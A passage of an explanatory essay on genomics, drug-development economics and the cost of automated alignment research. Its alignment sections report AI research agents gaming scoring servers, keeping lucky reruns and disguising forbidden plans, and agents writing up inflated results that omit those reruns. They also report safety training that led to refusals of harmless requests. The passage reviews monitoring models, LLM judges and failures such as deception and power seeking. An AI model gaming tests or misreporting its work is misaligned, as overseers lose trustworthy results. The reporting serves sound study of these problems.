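The rows are not strictly comparable, because the share of harmful variants probably differs between them. But AVI clearly beats its rivals on most variants that leave the protein unchanged, and those variants remain the hardest. The table does not cover the long stretches between genes. Weakness on non-coding variants matters because Wainschtein and colleagues attribute 79% of rare-variant heritability to them. In *Are Current AI Systems Unlocking Knowledge Discovery in Genomics?*, Orvieto (2026) doubts that larger models will solve the problem. He cites a comparison in which large DNA models offered no substantial advantage over the smaller, specialised methods of the previous decade, and says his own laboratory's new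 designs have brought only minor improvements.

The Atlas has already produced useful leads. Researchers at the Broad Institute used AVI to search the genome of a patient with severe epilepsy that earlier work had failed to diagnose, and it pointed to a variant in the gene *DNM1*. AlphaGenome predicted that the variant makes the cell cut the gene's message in the wrong place and produce an abnormally long protein, and experiments confirmed this. The case is a good test because the answer was not known beforehand, but Google DeepMind chose the example and does not report how many searches failed. In another test, Gareth Hawkes of the University of Exeter grouped rare variants in 54,000 people by their predicted effects and found 22% more non-coding associations.

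### Turning a score into evidence

A laboratory cannot use a raw score in a diagnosis. A score of 0.8 does not mean that a variant has an 80% chance of being harmful, and different programs use different scales. In 2022 Pejaver and colleagues, working with ClinGen, published a method for converting scores into the evidence points that laboratories use:

1. Collect missense variants that laboratories have already classified, and leave out any that the program saw in training.
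2. For each possible score, find the classified variants with similar scores and work out what share of them are harmful.
3. Adjust that share for how rare harmful variants are in practice. The team estimated that 4.4% of the missense variants a laboratory meets in disease genes are harmful, far fewer than in a collection of classified ones.
4. Set the thresholds cautiously, using the low end of the range of uncertainty.

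For REVEL, a widely used program that combines 13 older ones, the thresholds for evidence of harm are as follows.

| Strength | Share of such variants that are harmful | REVEL score | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supporting | at least 10% | 0.644 | 1 |
| Moderate | at least 21% | 0.773 | 2 |
| Strong | at least 61% | 0.932 | 4 |

Before this work, the 2015 rules treated all software predictions as supporting evidence at most. A prediction worth four points is still two short of "likely pathogenic", so a prediction alone is not enough to classify a variant as harmful. Under the new method, a software prediction and a variant's location in a critical part of the protein can together earn at most four points, because the programs already take location into account.

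Laboratories must also choose their program in advance. If ten independent programs each wrongly flagged 5% of harmless variants, about 40% of harmless variants would be flagged by at least one of them (1 − 0.95¹⁰). Real programs overlap a great deal, so the figure would be lower, but a laboratory that picked the most alarming result would still exaggerate the evidence.

Better models have not changed these weights much. Bergquist and colleagues calibrated AlphaMissense and two other newer programs in 2025. All three provided strong evidence of harm for some variants, but they improved only modestly on the older programs. AlphaGenome has no generally accepted calibration of this kind, and Google DeepMind states that it has not been validated or approved for any clinical use. For variants that may disrupt how the cell splices a gene's RNA, ClinGen's 2023 guidance lets laboratories count a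 high score from SpliceAI, an older program, as supporting evidence.

### Leaked answers

A test of a model is only as good as the separation between the training data and the test data. In 2015 Grimm and colleagues described two ways this separation can fail. The obvious one is that the same variants appear in both sets. The other is harder to spot, and arises because in many genes almost all the classified variants are harmful, while in many others almost all are harmless. A program can therefore score well by memorising which genes have mostly harmful variants, without learning anything about individual variants.

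Laboratories use software when they classify variants, so a model that agrees with older software will tend to agree with the labels. This may be why Tejura's group found more disagreements when it used only classifications that relied on neither software nor experiments.

Developers can avoid much of this by training without clinical labels, as AlphaMissense and Evo 2 do. Livesey and Marsh (2025) compared 97 programs with laboratory measurements of variants in 36 human proteins. Programs that did well on these measurements usually did well on clinical classifications too, especially if they had not trained on clinical labels. This is good evidence that the better models have learned something about proteins.

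It does not entirely rule out circularity in tests of models that learn from population frequencies. Laboratories classify many variants as benign because they are common, and AVI learns to recognise common variants. AVI may therefore do better on ClinVar than on the rare variants that doctors struggle to interpret. Testing it only on variants of similar rarity would help show the size of any gap.

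### Whose genomes are in the data

A harmless variant that is common only in an under-sampled population looks rare, so it remains a candidate cause of disease. For example, researchers had concluded from careful family studies that a variant in the gene *CIRH1A* caused a fatal childhood liver disease in Indigenous North American families. ExAC included four Latino participants with two copies of the variant and no history of liver disease. The consortium contacted two of them again and found that their livers were working normally. Lek and colleagues concluded that the variant is either harmless or not enough to cause the disease alone.

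Only about 138,000 of the people in gnomAD's fourth version, or 17%, have mainly non-European ancestry. Wainschtein and colleagues left non-European groups out of their heritability estimates because UK Biobank had fewer than 12,000 people in each. Models trained on the sequences of many species are less affected by this imbalance, but those also trained on the frequencies of human genetic variants are still somewhat affected.

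The problem seems to be partly one of sampling. Two variants that are rare in Europeans affect alkaline phosphatase, and Wainschtein's team found them in more than 3% of a group with African ancestry, with very similar effects. More varied data now exists. *Genomic data in the All of Us Research Program* (2024) reports that 77% of the first 245,388 people sequenced came from communities that medical research has under-represented. The next version of gnomAD will include All of Us data. In *gnomAD v5*, a thread on the project's forum, staff told N.M. that they could not give a precise release date because only three people were working on the main part of the release.

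## The case that the limits on medicine lay elsewhere

Once researchers know what a variant does, someone still has to choose a protein for a drug to act on, make the drug, show in trials that it helps patients, and persuade doctors to use it. Some people argue that neither sequencing nor interpretation determined how much patients gained, because these later steps are slower and far more expensive. Their main evidence is the drug industry's figures for spending and new drugs, which go back to 1950.

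### Eroom's law

In 2012 Jack Scannell, a neuroscientist who had become an investment analyst, and three colleagues divided the number of new drugs approved in the United States by the industry's inflation-adjusted research spending. The number of drugs per billion dollars had halved about every nine years since 1950, which amounts to about a 100-fold fall over sixty years. They called the trend Eroom's law, which is Moore's law backwards, because research tools had become cheaper over the same period. Scannell's later essay for the OECD, *Eroom's Law and the decline in the productivity of biopharmaceutical R&D*, counts DNA sequencing and the rapid screening of chemicals among those tools. The regulator still approved 20 to 30 drugs a year until about 2010, but companies spent more and more on each.

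Eroom's law shows that improvements in research tools before cheap sequencing did not stop the decline. It cannot show that cheap genomes failed to help, because sequencing costs collapsed only at the end of those sixty years and a drug usually takes 10 to 15 years to develop.

Scannell and his colleagues blamed the decline on four things:

- New drugs have to beat the old ones, which become cheap but no less effective when their patents expire.
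- Regulators have become more cautious since the 1960s.
- Companies got into the habit of answering problems with more money and staff.
- Researchers overestimated how much molecular biology and mass screening improve the odds that a drug will work in people.

The first three have little to do with research tools, so better tools may have helped while the total still fell. The fourth bears directly on sequencing. Suppose a company tests *N* candidate drugs in a laboratory model of a disease, such as sick mice, and takes the highest scorer into trials. If scores and real benefits both follow a bell curve, and *r* is the correlation between them, then

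expected benefit of the winner = *r* × expected top score among *N* candidates

with both measured in standard deviations. The top score averages about 3.2 among 1,000 candidates and 4.4 among 100,000. A company that tests 1,000 candidates in a model with a correlation of 0.4 can expect a benefit of about 1.3, and so can one that tests 100,000 in a model with a correlation of 0.3. This is a simplified version of the problem, but it agrees with Scannell's own work. Lubroth, in *A Conversation with Jack Scannell*, summarises that work as showing that a gain of roughly 0.1 in the correlation can offset a hundredfold increase in screening.

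Cheap sequencing could do a great deal for patients if it helps companies pick the right drug targets, but it will do little if it only adds to the list of possible ones.

### The trend since 2010

The decline stopped around 2010. Scannell's essay describes a modest recovery in which annual approvals roughly doubled, but more of the new drugs are for rare diseases and each has fewer eligible patients. Scannell attributes part of the recovery to genetics. When a fault in one gene causes a disease, researchers can identify the patients who have that fault and build a laboratory model that predicts fairly well how they will respond to a drug. Genetics has been much less useful for common diseases, which have no such simple cause.

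Scannell told Lubroth that drugs per billion dollars have since "bumped around flat". *The pharmaceutical productivity gap* (2024), a review of the 200 largest drug companies and more than 80,000 trials, also found that efficiency had stabilised. It described the improvement as unlikely to last because so many drugs still fail in late trials, and put the cost of a new drug at more than $3.5 billion.

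*A long view of pharmaceutical R&D productivity*, by the consultancy Deloitte, gives lower figures for the biggest companies, with the average cost of developing a drug rising from $1.19 billion in 2010 to $2.67 billion in 2025. Inflation explains much of that rise. Swissinfo's *Why drugs are becoming more expensive to develop*, which uses Deloitte's data, reports that costs rose 65% in the decade to 2024, or about 25% after inflation. The real cost would have more than doubled in that decade if Eroom's law had continued. Deloitte estimates that the companies earned a 7.0% return on research in 2025, or 2.9% without the GLP-1 drugs for diabetes and obesity.

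### Drugs with genetic support

The best-known drugs to come out of human genetics lower cholesterol by blocking a protein called PCSK9. In 2005 Jonathan Cohen, Helen Hobbs and their colleagues in Dallas sequenced the *PCSK9* gene in 128 people with unusually low cholesterol and found two variants that disable it. The next year they reported that Black Americans who carried such variants had an 88% lower risk of coronary heart disease. The variants had in effect acted as a lifelong PCSK9 blocker. In 2015 American regulators approved two drugs that block the protein. This is a good argument for sequencing as a source of drug ideas, but a weaker one for cheap genomes, because the Dallas group sequenced only one gene in a small group of people, before the new machines arrived.

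Whether the approach works in general is a statistical question. Minikel, Painter and colleagues (2024), in *Refining the impact of genetic evidence on clinical success*, took 29,476 pairs of a drug target and a disease from a commercial database of drug programmes. They counted a pair as genetically supported if human studies had linked the target's gene to that disease or a very similar one, which was true of about 7%. They then compared how often programmes went from their first human trials to the market:

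relative success = share of supported programmes that succeed ÷ share of unsupported programmes that succeed

The figure was 2.6, and it rose to 3.7 when the evidence came from a catalogue of single-gene diseases, where the responsible gene is usually clear.

The Codon's *Does genetic evidence really increase drug success by 2-3×?* identifies several problems with the data. Some drugs appear several times under nearly identical diseases, which could inflate the result if successful drugs are repeated more often. The analysis also ignores the direction of the effect, so if a disease arises because a gene has stopped working, the gene counts as support even for a drug that would block it further. The software that picks the responsible gene near an association is often wrong. The last two faults put unsupported programmes in the supported group, so they probably make the effect look smaller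 than it is.

Other groups have since repeated the comparison. In *ct-validation*, Kostiuk, Igumnov and colleagues (2026), who work for a drug discovery company, varied both the genetic evidence and the trial records. In *The Human Pleiotropic Map of GWAS Associations and Therapeutic Implications*, Tsepilov, Suveges and colleagues (2026) drew on 100,526 studies that link genetic variants to traits.

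| Study | Trial records | Relative success |
|---|---|---|
| Minikel and colleagues | Commercial database | 2.6 |
| Kostiuk and colleagues | Same database | 2.63 |
| Kostiuk and colleagues | Several public sources pooled | 1.52 |
| Tsepilov and colleagues | One public source | 2.76 |

The low figure comes mostly from the pooled trial records, which describe diseases less precisely. Those records also raise the overall success rate from 14% to 36%, and the ratio shrinks when success is common. The other three estimates agree closely but are not fully independent, because they share much of their genetic data. Tsepilov's group also trained its gene-picking software partly on targets from advanced clinical trials, which risks making the result circular. But *Benchmarking genome-wide association study causal gene prioritization for drug discovery* found that choosing the nearest gene predicted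 approved targets just as well as an Open Targets score of this kind, so the effect probably doesn't depend on the software.

The evidence is also mostly retrospective. For 18 of 38 marketed uses with known dates, the supporting association studies appeared in or after the year of launch. The result therefore shows that genetics would have pointed companies towards targets that worked, not that companies succeeded by using genetics.

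A 2.6-fold improvement is large by the industry's standards. If an ordinary programme has a 10% chance of success, one with genetic support has a 26% chance, and a company needs about four programmes for each new drug instead of ten. But even if every programme had genetic support and cost no more than before, the gain would reverse only about twelve years of Eroom's law.

More data also produces many leads that yield no drugs, at least for now. Minikel and colleagues looked at type 2 diabetes, where two large studies had raised the number of associated genes from 217 to 862. Of 19 genes linked to single-gene forms of the disease, 4 were targets of marketed drugs, compared with 2 (0.3%) of the 645 newly associated genes. Companies have had little time to work on the new genes, but earlier associations had a similar yield.

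### Why correct results go unused

Minikel and colleagues estimate that companies have tested only 1.1% of genetically supported combinations of gene and disease in patients. Many of the proteins involved are hard to reach with a drug, and most of the associations are recent. Drug programmes that started from a genetic finding took an average of 13 years to reach a first trial and 21 to reach approval. At that pace, a discovery made in 2012, when sequencing had just become cheap, would lead to an approved drug in 2033. The small number of drugs is therefore good evidence that genetic knowledge takes a long time to reach patients, but weak evidence that cheap sequencing produced no useful knowledge.

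Waiting does not always solve the problem, because trials can be too expensive even when the science is good. *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* (Teslo, 2026) gives the example of osteoporosis, which weakens the bones of many older women. Rats without ovaries lose bone in much the same way, and results in these rats predict human responses so well that 83.7% of osteoporosis drugs succeed in phase III, the large final trials, compared with 57.8% for all diseases. Yet only two candidates remain in late-stage development. Even women at high risk rarely break bones, so a trial has to follow 10,000 to 16,000 people for three to five years, at a cost of $500 million to $1 billion.

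Genetic tests can go unused too, even after the evidence is settled. Harmful variants in *BRCA1* and *BRCA2* are common enough among women with ovarian cancer that American guidelines recommend testing all patients with the usual form of the disease. The result can change which drugs a woman receives, and her relatives may learn that they are at risk in time to prevent a cancer. *Germline Genetic Testing After Cancer Diagnosis* (Kurian et al., 2023) linked cancer registries in California and Georgia to laboratory records and found that only about 39% of women diagnosed with ovarian cancer between 2013 and 2019 had been tested by 2021. Laboratories had been able to read and interpret these two genes for years. But cheaper sequencing does little for a woman whose doctor never orders the test. She also has to agree to it, and someone has to explain the result and contact her family.

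### Blekhman's argument and the reply to it

In *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* (2026), the biologist Ran Blekhman extends this argument to biology as a whole. AI systems can read the literature, propose hypotheses and analyse data in hours, but he argues that these tasks rarely determine how long a project takes. A grant takes 12 to 18 months from application to award, if it is awarded at all. Recruiting patients takes years. Breeding mice with the right genes takes many months, as do approvals for research on people or animals and agreements to share data. If reading and devising hypotheses take up 5% of a project, then by Amdahl's law doing them 100 times faster saves less than 5% of the time.

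His best example is Capable, a company that says it can go from designing a drug with AI to experimental data in 24 hours. Only one of the six parts of its system designs drugs. To reach that speed, the company also built its own mouse facility, had its protocols approved in advance and kept veterinarians on standby.

Blekhman's 5% is an illustration, and he does not measure how long each step takes in real projects. Laboratories also overlap the slow steps, for instance by writing the next grant application while the mice grow up. Capable's success suggests that money and planning can shorten some of these steps. Blekhman accepts this, and wants funders to decide on grants within weeks and universities to speed up their approvals.

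The best reply is that analysis can do more than finish sooner. It can also reduce the number of times anybody has to go through the slow steps. *Translating genome-wide association studies at multiple scales* attributes about half of drug failures to drugs that don't work and about a quarter to drugs that aren't safe. The cost of a new drug has to cover those failures:

cost per new drug = (cost of choosing a target + cost of developing and testing the drug) ÷ chance of success

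Faster analysis reduces only the first cost, which is small, but better analysis raises the chance of success and so reduces every cost per new drug. If the chance rises from 10% to 26%, the total cost per new drug falls by more than 60%, even if each trial is as slow and expensive as before. Amdahl's law doesn't account for this because it applies when the slow steps happen a fixed number of times.

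Teslo discusses a more ambitious version of the reply, from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. When the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel pointed out in an interview that most trials fail because the drug does not work, Amodei speculated that better-designed drugs would cut trials to about a year. Teslo objects that a trial's length is separate from its chance of success, since researchers testing a drug that is nearly certain to work still have to recruit patients and wait for their bones to break or their tumours to grow. This seems right, but it does not undermine the claim about cost. Better targets would mean fewer failures for each drug that succeeds, even though any particular drug would take about as long to reach patients.

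So far AI has mainly improved the molecules, not the choice of target. Santoro (2026) cites a Boston Consulting Group analysis of about two dozen molecules discovered with AI. Between 80% and 90% succeeded in phase I, which mainly tests safety, against a historical rate of about half. In phase II, the first real test of whether a drug helps patients, around 40% succeeded, which is no better than usual, though the sample is small. Genetic support shows the opposite pattern. In the figures that Kostiuk and colleagues reproduced, programmes with genetic support were only 1.08 times as likely as others to get through phase I, but about 1.6 times as likely to get through phase II.

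Better choices may depend on trials. Teslo points out that most AI systems for drug development are trained mainly on data from cells and animals, which are imperfect stand-ins for patients, and that the human data they lack comes from small early trials. She proposes making those trials easier to start by copying Australia, where most need only an ethics committee's approval and a notice to the regulator. People in the industry told her that Australian sites can begin dosing patients about twice as fast as American ones.

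## How cheap alignment experiments have become

Most of the slow steps in developing a drug involve patients or animals, but many alignment experiments need neither. A researcher thinks of a way to change a model's behaviour, writes code to train the model and tests the result, all on a computer. AI research agents can now repeat this cycle hundreds of times in a few days. The best cost figures come from two 2026 studies published by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. No public body seems to track the cost of alignment experiments as NHGRI tracked the cost of sequencing, so these figures don't show how the cost has changed over time.

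### One problem and one score

In April 2026 Wen, Qiu and colleagues reported in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that they had given nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 an open problem called weak-to-strong supervision, which is to train a strong model using only a weaker model's answers. The weak model stands in for humans, who may one day have to supervise AI systems smarter than themselves. In this experiment the strong model was about eight times the size of the weak one, and the main task was to judge which of two chat replies is better.

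Wen and colleagues chose this problem partly because it has a clear measure of success:

gap recovered = (student's score − weak teacher's score) ÷ (score after training on correct answers − weak teacher's score)

Suppose the weak model is right 60% of the time and the strong model would reach 80% after training on correct answers. If the strong model reaches 65% after training on the weak model's answers, it has recovered 0.25 of the 20-point gap.

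Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods, and the best recovered 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, working a combined 800 hours. Computing and use of the Claude models cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

Each agent had its own workspace, a forum where it could read the others' findings, and a server that scored its predictions. Each also started from a different, deliberately vague suggestion, such as using the model's internal workings. Without these suggestions the agents soon settled on similar ideas and made much less progress, though they still recovered almost three times as much of the gap as the human-tuned methods. The agents did worse when given a prescribed sequence of steps. Many of their methods were simple. One trained the strong model on the half of the examples where the weak model was most confident, then more cautiously on all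 of them, and recovered 0.68 of the gap.

The comparison favors the agents, who had many more hours than the human researchers and could invent methods, while the researchers only tuned existing ones. The agents could also submit answers to the same test as often as they liked, which biases their best result upwards. If the noise in a score follows a bell curve, the best of 150 runs of one unchanged method will typically be about 2.6 standard deviations above that method's true average.

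Some agents went further and cheated:

- On maths problems, one noticed that the most common answer was usually right and ignored the weak model altogether.
- On coding problems, agents ran the code to see whether it worked, which also made the weak model unnecessary.
- Some trained the same method with many random starting points, kept the luckiest result and built on it.
- Some extracted correct answers from the scoring server. They submitted the same predictions twice, changing one answer, and saw which version scored higher.

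None of the researchers had predicted these tricks, and agents found new ones after the researchers patched the test. Limiting submissions helped only when agents were allowed about ten over hundreds of hours of work. Anthropic disqualified the entries it caught.

Wen and colleagues therefore tried two of the agents' methods on other kinds of data, allowing changes only to the settings. The best one recovered 0.94 of the gap on maths and 0.47 on coding, about twice the human result. The other recovered 0.75 on maths but made the model worse on coding. A trial on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's training system improved the score by half a point, which was within the noise. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) calls the method in that trial the agents' most effective. But Wen and colleagues identify it as one that recovered 0.78, and another recovered 0.93, so the best method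 may not have been tested on a production model.

### Ten alignment failures

In August, Chen, Wen and Kirchner described an experiment with AI agents in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. For each of ten kinds of bad behaviour, five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, looking for a way to train the behaviour out of a small open model. Each attempt could use one graphics processor for about 30 minutes.

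The score was the share of the gap a method closed between the untrained model's result and a perfect one. Each behaviour had three to five benchmarks, and the agents tried to raise the geometric mean across them, which falls below the ordinary average when results are uneven. A method that closes 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and 10% on a third has an ordinary average of 63% but a geometric mean of 43%. Chen and colleagues repeated the training on a larger model, and the last column shows how much larger it was.

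| Failure | What the model does | Gap closed | Larger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a measure of success instead of doing what the user wants | 96% | 2× |
| Deception | Under pressure, asserts what it has shown it knows to be false | 82% | 4.5× |
| Prompt injection | Follows instructions hidden in the data it processes | 79% | 2× |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with a disguised harmful request | 67% | 1.8× |
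| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes | 60% | 2× |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it should not | 57% | 3.7× |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or covert actions to gain an advantage | 41% | 4.7× |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source does not support | 40% | 2.7× |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it does not know | 39% | 2× |
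| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief | 26% | 2× |

The average is 59%. For all ten failures, the top method also beat the untrained model on an extra benchmark that the agents never saw. The selected methods still worked on the larger models, though these had at most 14 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), which is small by current standards.

The claim that the methods preserve general ability is weaker. Each method had to pass tests of knowledge, maths and instruction-following, but the tests were so small that a method could pass with a drop of less than about 11 to 13 points. Instruction-following scores fell in all ten cases, and by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them, so the agents may have traded some usefulness for safety.

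Results depended heavily on the choice of benchmarks. When a team could see its score on only one prompt-injection benchmark, its best method closed 71% of the gap there and 69% on the hidden benchmark. On the two others it closed 2% and −12%, meaning the model got worse on the second. Similarly, three teams each worked on a single jailbreak benchmark, and their winning methods barely changed the average score on benchmarks they had not seen. Some of the gains also came from refusing harmless requests.

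Even with several benchmarks, a higher score did not always mean a safer model. Chen and colleagues also tested some methods with Petri, a tool in which one AI model invents a scenario and holds a conversation with the model under test, and a judge rates the worst behaviour from 1 to 10 (lower is better). On deception, the untrained model scored 7.5, a method from the middle of the ranking 5.4 and the winner 5.7. On prompt injection, the scores were 8.7, 2.5 and 2.1. Most of the improvement came from reaching the middle of the ranking, and the many further experiments added little that Petri could detect. Chen and colleagues caution that four methods on each of two failures are too few to settle this.

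To compare the agents with people, Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers who had worked on AI safety for an average of 2.5 years. The researchers had up to eight hours per idea, and their ideas covered seven of the ten failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. On three of the seven, no human idea both passed the ability tests and scored above zero. But the researchers never saw how their ideas performed and could not improve them, while the agents' result is the best of about 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues accept that this is not a direct comparison. Agents given a human idea as a starting point did no better in 30 runs than agents without one did in another 30.

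The most ambitious test used a current model to train a slightly more capable one. Over about 60 hours, Claude Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 sets of training data on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. The best set, with only about 2,400 examples, closed 65% of the safety gap as measured by Petri. The released Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full alignment training, closed 72%. The result is impressive, but Sonnet 5 chose its best set using the same audit used for the comparison with the released model. The early version had already received some alignment training, and the audit covered only the ten failures.

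Chen and colleagues designed this study to make cheating harder. The agents never saw the benchmark questions, the operating system blocked access to the hidden ones, and a monitoring model read each method's code before it could run. Another check of 1,601 methods found cheating in 39, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, the agent re-ran the same method to get a better score, which one agent described as "a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Others imitated the format of a benchmark or disguised a forbidden plan. None of the winning methods was among the 39. Claude Opus 4.8, the same model that did the research, confirmed the suspected cases, and Chen and colleagues do not report how many it would miss.

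### The work people kept

In April, people did the following:

- chose the problem, the models and the measure of success
- built three sets of data and removed patterns that an agent could exploit
- tuned the older methods for comparison
- built the agents' workspaces and wrote the vague starting suggestions
- looked for cheating, patched the test and disqualified entries
- read the winning methods and tried them on new data and on Sonnet 4

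In August, people did these things:

- chose the ten failures and the models to train
- read about 25 questions and 25 model answers from each candidate benchmark, to check that its answer key was right and that it really measured the behaviour
- wrote the rules and the instructions for the agents and their monitors
- decided which benchmarks to hide and which ability tests a method had to pass
- recruited the 28 researchers and arranged reviews of their ideas

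The agents did almost everything between these tasks, including surveying the literature, proposing methods, writing code, training models and choosing what to try next.

Each failure in the August benchmark checks needed four to six benchmarks, including the hidden one, or 200 to 300 questions and answers. If a researcher spent two minutes checking each, that would take about 7 to 10 hours, or $1,000 to $1,500 per failure at the $150 an hour that Chen and colleagues paid their human researchers. Five agents working for the full 48 hours at about $4 an hour each cost $960, excluding graphics processors. The two minutes is a guess, and candidates that failed the check would raise the cost, but checking the benchmarks probably cost about as much as running the agents that used them.

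### The bill for the April study

The $18,000 is one of several costs. The table below breaks them down the way the Yale group did for one genome in 2011. Wen and colleagues published few of their own costs, so the figure for tuning the older methods is an estimate, based on one or two people working eight hours a day at the $150 rate from August.

| Step | Done by | Cost | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
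| Choosing the problem and measure | People | Unknown | Unknown |
| Building and cleaning three data sets | People | Unknown | Unknown |
| Tuning older methods for comparison | Two people | $8,400 to $16,800, plus unknown computing | 7 days |
| Building the agents' workspaces and scoring server | People | Unknown | Unknown |
| Proposing, coding and running experiments | Nine agents | About $18,000 | 5 days |
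| Finding and disqualifying cheats | People | Unknown | Unknown |
| Reading and understanding the methods | People | Unknown | Unknown |
| Testing on maths and coding | Unclear | Unknown | Unknown |
| Trial on Sonnet 4 | People | Unknown | Unknown |

The agents' work cost $18,000, so it was more than half of the total only if everything else cost less than that. At $150 an hour, $18,000 pays for 120 hours, or three weeks of one person's time. The paper has five authors, and they report putting "substantial effort" into making the data hard to exploit, so the agents were probably the smaller expense. If so, by Amdahl's law, even free agents would cut the total by less than half. If the other work cost $54,000, they would cut it by a quarter.

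Some of the unknown costs are unlikely to recur. Wen and colleagues have released their data and code, so another group can start with a problem that already has a scoring system. They also needed far less time to understand and check the agents' methods than they would have needed to invent those methods themselves. The total cost of a second study on the same problem could therefore be much closer to the cost of the agents alone.

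When the models are large, the price of the agents also excludes much of the expense. Chen and colleagues ran twelve agents for a week on a model with 32 billion parameters, and another twelve on one with 72 billion. Each agent had eight graphics processors. At $4 an hour, the agents in one run would cost about $8,000, but the roughly 16,000 hours of processor time would cost $32,000 at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. Cheaper agents would not reduce the processor cost. The prices of $22 an hour in April and $4 in August also do not show a fivefold fall, because only the April price includes computing for the experiments.

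### Where agents did worse

Both Anthropic studies gave agents plenty of room to improve on the starting point and quick feedback on each attempt. Owen and Bye (2026) set a harder test in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, a study for the research group Epoch AI. They asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to invent a training technique that would beat a strong existing one. Each model had 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access. Owen and Bye compared the results with a recent method that neither model had seen, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes.

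Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain when Owen and Bye compared scores after similar amounts of training time. The most generous estimate was 35%, but it didn't account for Sol's method slowing training down. Even the smaller gain appeared to come from copying earlier methods. Epoch AI's figure for Fable 5 was 2%, and Owen and Bye say its method failed to improve performance.

The write-ups made both attempts look better than they were. Each model had repeated almost identical training runs and kept the luckiest scores, and the transcripts show that both recognised this would inflate the results. Fable 5's write-up mentioned the repeats only in passing, and Sol's left them out. Both also overstated how original their methods were. Owen and Bye had to check every result themselves, and the bill for graphics processors does not include that work.

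Knowing the human method helped, but not enough to match its performance. Two newer models had probably seen the method in their training data. GPT-6 Astra got the best score by partly rebuilding it without mentioning it, while Claude Fable 5.1 began to rebuild it but stopped after several poor results. Neither matched the original, and neither did Fable 5 when Owen and Bye gave it the paper. Both having the idea and carrying it out were therefore part of the difficulty.

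Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents two research questions whose answers nobody had yet published. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had worked on the original projects rejected both results. This appears to be the work that MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) attributes to CRUX, a Princeton project whose members recorded their predictions before the agents started. Two rejections are a very small sample, and researchers may judge rival answers to their own questions harshly, but they are also well placed to notice when a result only looks finished.

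Three things could explain why the agents did well in one set of studies and badly in the other. In April the older methods had recovered only 23% of the gap, which left room for easy gains, whereas Epoch AI started from a strong method. The Anthropic agents could also learn from hundreds of short experiments, which is harder when each training run is expensive. And they could see from a score when they had succeeded, while researchers in the Princeton project had to judge whether a whole piece of research was sound. The studies also differ in their models and budgets, so comparing them cannot separate these explanations.

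### Transcripts and labels

Like sequencing machines, cheap experiments produce a lot of material that somebody has to read, such as the transcripts of automated audits. In the run on the 32-billion-parameter model, Petri scored 340 versions of the model that the agents submitted and held 548 conversations with each, or about 186,000 in total. A person who spent five minutes on each conversation would need about 15,500 hours, or nearly eight working years.

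Nobody read all the transcripts, and another AI model scored them. In the main August experiments, Claude Sonnet 4.6 both held the conversations and judged them. People usually measure a judge's accuracy by scoring some transcripts themselves and comparing the results. Anthropic's *Introducing Bloom* (2025), which describes a related tool, reports a test of eleven models on 40 transcripts that people had scored by hand. The best judge, Claude Opus 4.1, had a rank correlation of 0.86 with the human scores, where 1 would mean exactly the same order. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a correlation of 0.75. This is good enough to rank methods that differ a lot, but 40 transcripts are too few to reveal much about rare failures, and a judge can put transcripts in the right order while scoring them all too leniently.

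Another growing pile consists of features, patterns of activity inside a model that seem to correspond to a concept, such as a place or a type of error in code. Researchers find them by training a second network to break the model's internal activity into many parts, only a few of which are active at once. In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Templeton and colleagues extracted 34 million from Claude 3 Sonnet, about 12 million of which were active on their sample of text. At a minute each, labelling 12 million features by hand would take 200,000 hours, so models do this too:

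1. A program collects passages of text that make the feature active.
2. A model reads them and writes a short label.
3. Another model uses the label to predict which new passages will make the feature active, and the share it gets right becomes the label's score.

The score measures whether a label predicts when a feature is active, which is easier than showing what the feature does in the model. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (Heap et al., 2025) applied the method to networks with random parameters, which have learned nothing. The labels scored about as well as they did on trained models, so a high average score is weak evidence that the labels describe anything a model has learned. Geneticists met a similar problem in protein databases, where a plausible label could have been copied from entry to entry, many steps from any experiment.

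Automated reading is also weak at judging research. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) tested agents on research from the first idea to the finished paper, and concluded that an automated reviewer "cannot be trusted in isolation" and that computing power was not the bottleneck.

Disagreements about how to read a transcript can change a study's main result. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tried to estimate how long a software task GPT-5.6 Sol can handle, measured by the time a skilled person would need. The estimate depended heavily on how METR detected and treated runs in which the model had cheated. *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* (Buntz, 2026) gives a figure of about 11.3 hours if every instance of cheating counts as a failure. More runs would have narrowed the statistical uncertainty, but METR would still have had to decide what counted as success.

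Companies still spend heavily on automated tests. OpenAI reported using the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an A100 graphics processor, or about 80 years on a single processor, to search for universal jailbreaks, which are prompts that get past a model's safeguards on many different requests. It also employed human experts and outside testers to look for gaps.

### Code review and security flaws

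Software developers have used AI to produce work quickly for longer than alignment researchers have, and their experience gives some idea of which work grows as a result. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a company that had ordered its staff to double their output with AI. The number of proposed code changes per developer doubled, and the share that the company later reversed did not rise. This is evidence that writing code faster need not make it worse, though a change is reversed only after somebody notices a problem. Reviewers also had more changes to check, and their number did not double along with the code.

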